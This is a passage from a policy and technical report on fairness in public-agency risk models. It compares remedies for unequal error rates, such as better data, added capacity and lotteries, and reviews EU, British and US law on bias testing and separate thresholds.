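In the worked example, replacing people's scores with their group's base rate cannot equalize the average scores of honest people, which are 14.8% in A and 9.8% in B. Replacing every score in B would raise B's average only to 11.1%. Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle with COMPAS. The office could equalize the average scores of people who do have the problem, but only by discarding the scores of about 80% of group A. At a threshold of 40%, it would then find only 11% of A's cases and 25% of B's, so the gap in missed cases would reverse.

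Pleiss and colleagues call the method unsatisfactory because it helps nobody in the group with the larger error and withholds information about randomly chosen people. They prove that no other calibrated solution would make fewer errors. In a test on heart disease, the two age groups had similar error costs from the start, so the adjustment did little harm. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most cases.

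The method is available in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, so an agency could apply it without noticing what it does. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such tools, warns that it sacrifices performance for one group and does not guarantee a fair result. An auditor should ask which scores the software changed and whether officials know about the changes.

### Better data for the group scored worst

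Better data can narrow a gap without requiring the office to treat people with equal scores differently. In the example, the model ranks people less well in B than in A, and 140 people in B have a score of 20%. Suppose new records show that 40 of them have a risk of 55% and the other 100 have a risk of 6%. The office then checks everyone with a score above 40%, including these 40, and uses its remaining 120 checks on a random three-quarters of the people who score 40%.

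| 260 checks | Old data | Better data for B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 124 | 130 |
| Wrongful flags, A and B | 104 and 32 | 86 and 44 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 12.7% and 3.6% | 10.5% and 4.9% |
| False negative rate, A and B | 47% and 75% | 54% and 59% |

Adding records about B shrinks both gaps and helps the office find more cases. But some honest people in B are still worse off, because the new records put them among the 40 with a higher score. The records may also not exist if B's members have changed address often or worked for employers who report late, and collecting more about them intrudes on their privacy. In a system that counts warning signs, more records can even produce more wrongful matches.

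*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research in which adding data, or correcting for bias in existing data, improved both fairness and accuracy. Pleiss and colleagues also conclude from the COMPAS case that the most useful change would be a better model for Black defendants. An agency should therefore find out what better data would cost before it accepts worse decisions for the sake of equality. New data will not always narrow the gap, because it can improve predictions mainly for the group that the model already serves well.

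### More places, or more time for each case

An agency that offers help can reach more people in the worse-served group by adding places, without taking any from the other group. The office now reaches 53% of the people in need in A and 25% in B. To reach 53% in B, it would need 169 more places for B, enough for all 140 people who score 20% and 29 of those who score 10%. It would then reach 31 more people in need. People in A who score 20% would still get nothing, so the office would be treating equal scores unequally. Sharing the new places by score alone would avoid that but close less of the gap. The prediction-access ratio can help an agency decide whether the money would do more good if spent on improving the model.

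Going from 260 checks to 600, however, would wrongly flag many more honest claimants in both groups. Extra staff would help these claimants more by reviewing flagged files before anyone contacts the claimant, as long as the reviewers dismiss wrongful flags equally well in both groups.

### Lotteries for scarce help

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that agencies should often allocate scarce help by lottery. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person can have a claim to a good even if someone else has a slightly stronger one. Always giving the good to the strongest claimant overrides the weaker claims completely, while a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims gives every claimant a chance.

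Prediction errors strengthen the argument for a partial lottery. A person with a score of 39% may be in greater need than one with a score of 41%, but a fixed cut-off between them would exclude the needier person every time. If several agencies use similar models, they may all turn the same person away. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, Jain and colleagues found that a partial lottery could cut the share of people rejected by everyone by over 20%, while lowering the expected success rate by about 2 points.

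Jain and colleagues tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, with places for 25% of job seekers. When all the places went to the people with the highest scores, 63.3% of those selected remained unemployed for at least a year. Giving half the places to the highest scorers and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cut-off reduced this share by only 0.8 percentage points.

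Another version used 11 models, each trained on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all the models selected got a place, and everyone else's chance depended on how many models selected them. For one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery near the cut-off. Disagreement between models can therefore show where there is little basis for a firm ranking.

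Lotteries can produce results that seem plainly unfair. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could give a scarce medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger, while another patient dies without it. Jain and colleagues accept the point and would leave very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. Critics also doubt that anyone can measure the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues reply that every way of allocating help, including ranking by risk, faces this problem. They add that the loss from a lottery may be smaller than it appears, because the ranking was never as accurate as it looked.

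A lottery may not close a gap between groups. Suppose the office gives 100 of its 260 places to everyone who scores 60% and draws lots for the other 160 among people who score 40% or 20%, giving those at 40% twice the chance. It would reach about 108 people in need instead of 124, including 45% of those in A and 24% of those in B. The gap narrows from 28 points to 21, but only because A does worse. Separate thresholds would equalize the groups and reach slightly more people in need, so this lottery has to be justified by individual claims.

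Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because courts should judge each defendant on the evidence, not in comparison with others. Benefit checks are a less clear case. Nobody has a claim to be inspected, but when staff can check only some of the people with the same score, a recorded random draw is fairer than letting an inspector choose out of habit. Checking a small random sample of people below the threshold would also give auditors the outcomes they need to measure missed cases.

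### Doing without the model

If no remedy reduces the gap to an acceptable level, the agency can stop using the model, but it still has to choose whom to check. If the office picked its 260 people at random, the false positive rate would be 13% in both groups. Honest members of A would be slightly more likely to be checked than under the model, and honest members of B much more likely. The office would find 38 cases instead of 124 and make 222 wrongful checks instead of 136.

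Returning the decision to caseworkers may not remove the gap either. When caseworkers in Amsterdam took over again, they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, and in Allegheny County the racial gap in investigations was larger before screeners had the tool. The agency should measure the errors of the model's replacement, using the same groups and the same number of checks. Sometimes the replacement is a different kind of evidence, such as the employer records that Sweden's benefits agency now compares with parents' claims.

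## What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act, Britain's equality duty and US federal guidance all require public bodies to examine how their risk models affect people's rights. None of them specifies a fairness measure, a maximum gap between groups or the score at which an agency may flag someone. But discrimination law rules out some remedies an auditor might suggest, especially separate thresholds for different races or sexes.

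### Which models the EU treats as high-risk

Most of the duties in the AI Act (European Union, 2024) apply to systems it lists as high-risk. These include systems that help public authorities decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Under European Commission guidance, a model can be high-risk even if it only picks files for an official to read and doesn't make the decision itself. *Essential Services*, the Commission's page of worked examples, classifies a system that flags sickness-benefit applications for a fraud check as high-risk even if a case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension.

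Support models can be high-risk too. The Commission's examples include sharing out limited home-care hours and ranking applications for unemployment support when resources are short. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the category, provided nobody uses its output to decide who gets priority. A capacity threshold sets priorities, so a model that uses one to ration an essential service will usually be high-risk.

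Some public risk models may still fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The Act's recitals exclude administrative tax proceedings from the high-risk category for law enforcement, and most tax returns are not benefit claims, so the category for benefits may not cover them either. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system also exclude some simple statistical methods and mention logistic regression, the method behind the French Caf model. It is unclear how far that exclusion reaches, so an auditor should ask the agency for its legal reasoning.

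### Testing for bias under the AI Act

Article 9 requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, to test it before use against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider chooses the metrics and the thresholds. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against any it finds. An agency that builds its own model has these duties as well as those of a user.

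The technical documentation must cover the measures used to assess potentially discriminatory impacts and the system's accuracy for particular groups. An agency could arguably comply while reporting very little. At a threshold of 40%, the example model classifies 81% of group A and 89% of group B correctly, but these figures do not show how large the gap in wrongful flags is or that the model misses a larger share of the cases in B.

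The Act does not require an independent audit of benefit models. Providers assess their own compliance, and only certain biometric systems on the high-risk list need assessment by an outside body.

A European standard on managing bias may add detail. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a draft dated November 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, its scope includes bias that is unwanted by the provider and user "according to their specification of the AI system". This wording suggests that agencies will still have to decide which gaps are too large. If the standard did set a limit, a technical committee would be making a decision about rights that usually belongs to legislators and courts. *Standardised bias?* lists legitimacy among the limits of relying on standards in this way.

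### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm those groups, how staff will oversee it, and what the public bodies will do if harm occurs. They must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

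On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires these assessments, does not mention error rates, but an agency can hardly describe the risk of harm to a group without estimating how often the model wrongly flags its members.

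An assessor could also complete the exercise in words alone. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded research projects, though it is advice and not official EU guidance. The method rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, and by design, it produces no numerical score (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). That makes sense when comparing harms as different as lost privacy and lost income. But two assessors could rate the same gap in wrongful flags differently, so an auditor should attach the underlying counts.

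### Sensitive data and start dates

Testing for ethnic or disability bias requires data that European privacy law protects especially strictly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, adding Article 4a, which allows agencies to use such data to find and correct bias. This permission already applies, both to agencies that develop a system and to those that use one. However, the article states that it creates no obligation for users of high-risk systems to run the tests.

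To meet the conditions, the agency must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out handing the records to an outside auditor, but the agency can run the auditor's tests itself and send back the totals, as Amsterdam did. Deleting the records makes it harder to repeat a test after launch, so the agency should keep the group totals and plan how to obtain the data again. The special rules do not cover sex or age, so agencies can test for gaps on either under ordinary data-protection law.

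The main duties for benefit models, including the impact assessment, start on 2 December 2027. A model already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make even unchanged models comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The amendment does not specify whether moving the threshold counts as a design change, although a new threshold can alter the size and direction of the gap between groups.

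### The British equality duty and the Bridges judgment

In Great Britain, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This requirement, known as the public sector equality duty, governs how an agency reaches a decision but does not guarantee a particular result.

The leading case on software concerns facial recognition. South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff and compared people's faces with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a local civil-liberties campaigner, sued. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force had broken the equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

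The force raised several defences that benefit agencies also use. Its supplier had kept details of the training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court held that the force still had to satisfy itself about bias. Officers reviewed each match before acting on it, but the court said that the duty concerns process and that humans also make mistakes. The force had examined the sex and race of people behind false alerts, but the system had deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so nobody could tell how often it made mistakes in each group.

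After *Bridges*, a benefit agency with the same gap in its records will struggle to argue that it has checked for bias. The judgment makes it risky to run a model without testing its effects by race or sex. The court asked for reasonable steps but did not specify a statistical test for auditors to use.

Government policy, though not statute, also requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The template covers performance, risks and impact assessments, but it does not require error rates for each group.

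Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, according to the Public Law Project, a legal charity that gave evidence to the committee. DWP promised to publish fairness analyses with its 2023–24 accounts, but declined to give further detail on how it would prevent unfair effects. DWP therefore chose its own measures and limits for its 2025 assessment of the advances model.

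### Federal guidance and state law in the United States

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices when they use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. An agency could argue that a score used only to select cases for review does not meet this definition. That argument would be harder to make in the European examples.

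The 2025 memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The assessments must consider effects on civil rights, but the memorandum does not specify how to measure those effects or how large an effect is acceptable. It also dropped an instruction in the previous version, from March 2024, to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups.

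American law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, while disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

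In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Title VI covers many state and county agencies that use risk models. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, individuals had been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so they depended on the government to enforce the rules. President Trump had also revoked the 2021 order on racial equity that had opened tax records to the study of audit disparities.

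But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under fair-housing and employment law, and the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies and federally funded programmes to give disabled people meaningful access. Some states go further. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local government from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race or sex. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies' AI systems to be assessed for disparate impact.

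New York City specifies a fairness measure for automated hiring tools, though not for benefit models. Employers in the city that use these tools must publish the results of a yearly bias audit, including selection rates by sex and ethnic group and the ratios between them. The city sets no required ratio.

### When separate thresholds are unlawful

Suppose A and B are ethnic groups, and the office allocates its 260 checks to equalize false positive rates. As calculated earlier, it would check 40% of the people in B who score 20%, but nobody in A with the same score. In Britain this would be direct discrimination, because the office would treat people in B less favourably on account of their ethnicity.

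A good motive is no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords found that the council had discriminated against a 61-year-old man, although it had only meant to help pensioners.

Even accurate statistics may not justify treating groups differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, citing figures that police arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The US Supreme Court struck the law down because the link between sex and drunk driving was too weak to justify treating all young men differently. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to set different prices for men and women.

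How strictly the law treats separate thresholds depends on the characteristic.

| Groups defined by | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Race | No defence of justification | The agency needs a compelling reason and narrowly tailored means |
| Sex | No defence of justification | The agency needs an "exceedingly persuasive" reason |
| Age | Lawful if proportionate to a legitimate aim | A rational reason usually satisfies the Constitution, but federally funded programmes face statutory limits |
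| Disability | Agencies may treat disabled people more favourably | Agencies may generally treat disabled people more favourably |

A British agency could require a higher score before checking disabled claimants, for whom an inspection may be especially hard. In the United States, setting different thresholds by race is very unlikely to survive a legal challenge after the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions in 2023. The law on sex is less settled. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS even though it took sex into account, because including sex made the scores more accurate. A score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk, as happened in Broward County.

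Britain's narrow exception for positive action lets an agency take proportionate steps if it reasonably thinks that people with a protected characteristic face a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs or participate at an unusually low rate. The exception suits decisions about support better than decisions about inspection. An agency that missed many people in need in group B could advertise its programme to that group or fund extra advisers. Taking places from higher-scoring members of group A would be much harder to defend. The EU's Race Equality Directive similarly lets member states adopt measures to compensate for ethnic disadvantage, so an agency in the EU should look for a basis in national law.

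### What an auditor can still recommend

These rules still allow most other remedies. An auditor can recommend better data, a different target, a different common threshold or more staff. These changes can narrow a gap without treating two people with the same score differently because of their group.

The law is less clear on using group membership while designing a model. Amsterdam's reweighting used nationality in training but not when scoring an applicant. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed, but accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. By analogy, an agency takes less legal risk by comparing several models and choosing a less harmful one before launch than by changing people's results afterwards.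 However, *Ricci* was an employment case, and courts may treat benefit models differently. US employment law also expressly bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on job tests, but this ban does not cover benefit checks.

The agency can also vary the threshold by household circumstances. For instance, it could require a higher score before checking any household without savings, whatever its ethnicity. The auditor should still test the new rule, because a neutral criterion can put one group at a disadvantage.

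### Justifying a common threshold

A single threshold can be unlawful, because British and EU law also forbid indirect discrimination. This occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the body using it cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Claimants do not have to explain why the rule disadvantages their group, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). In that case, older and ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often for reasons that nobody could identify.

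The courts have not fixed how large the disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The court thought the difference seemed too small, but added that a small gap could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords later accepted that the gap was large enough but found the rule justified.

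Here, as in an audit, the choice of ratio affected how large the disparity looked. Women were 0.89 times as likely as men to meet the condition, which looks minor, but 1.38 times as likely to fail it. An auditor who gives a court only one of these figures helps one side make its argument.

Proportionality also applies to the choice of threshold. In the worked example, the office gains nothing, by its own valuation, from checking the people who score exactly 40%. These checks also fall mainly on one ethnic group, since 120 of the 160 people are in A. The office would therefore struggle to show that the checks are necessary. It could reply that it has undervalued the cases it finds, but it would then have to explain why its figures were wrong.

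### Should the law fix a measure?

An agency that chooses its own fairness test can pick one that its model will pass. The Swedish benefits agency and DWP both used lenient tests of their own design. A binding measure would stop this, let Parliament compare departments, and give claimants a standard they could enforce in court.

But a single measure would suit some uses badly, because inspections and support call for different measures. A fixed limit can also be too lenient for an agency that checks very few people and impossible for another to meet. If the law applied the four-fifths range to false positive rates, the office in the example would need a better model or separate thresholds to comply, unless it flagged everybody. The law largely forbids separate thresholds for racial groups, so a binding limit could push agencies towards one kind of discrimination to avoid another.

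A law is easier to defend if it fixes what agencies must report but lets them decide how much difference between groups to tolerate. New York City's hiring rule works roughly this way. A similar rule for public risk models could require agencies to report each group's flags and errors at the planned threshold and at nearby ones. It could also require them to set and explain their tolerance beforehand, so that outsiders could check how they used their discretion.

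However, publication alone is a weak remedy. DWP published its ratios, acknowledged that the model worked poorly for older claimants, and kept using it. The figures matter only if a regulator or court can make the agency justify the gap or stop using the model.
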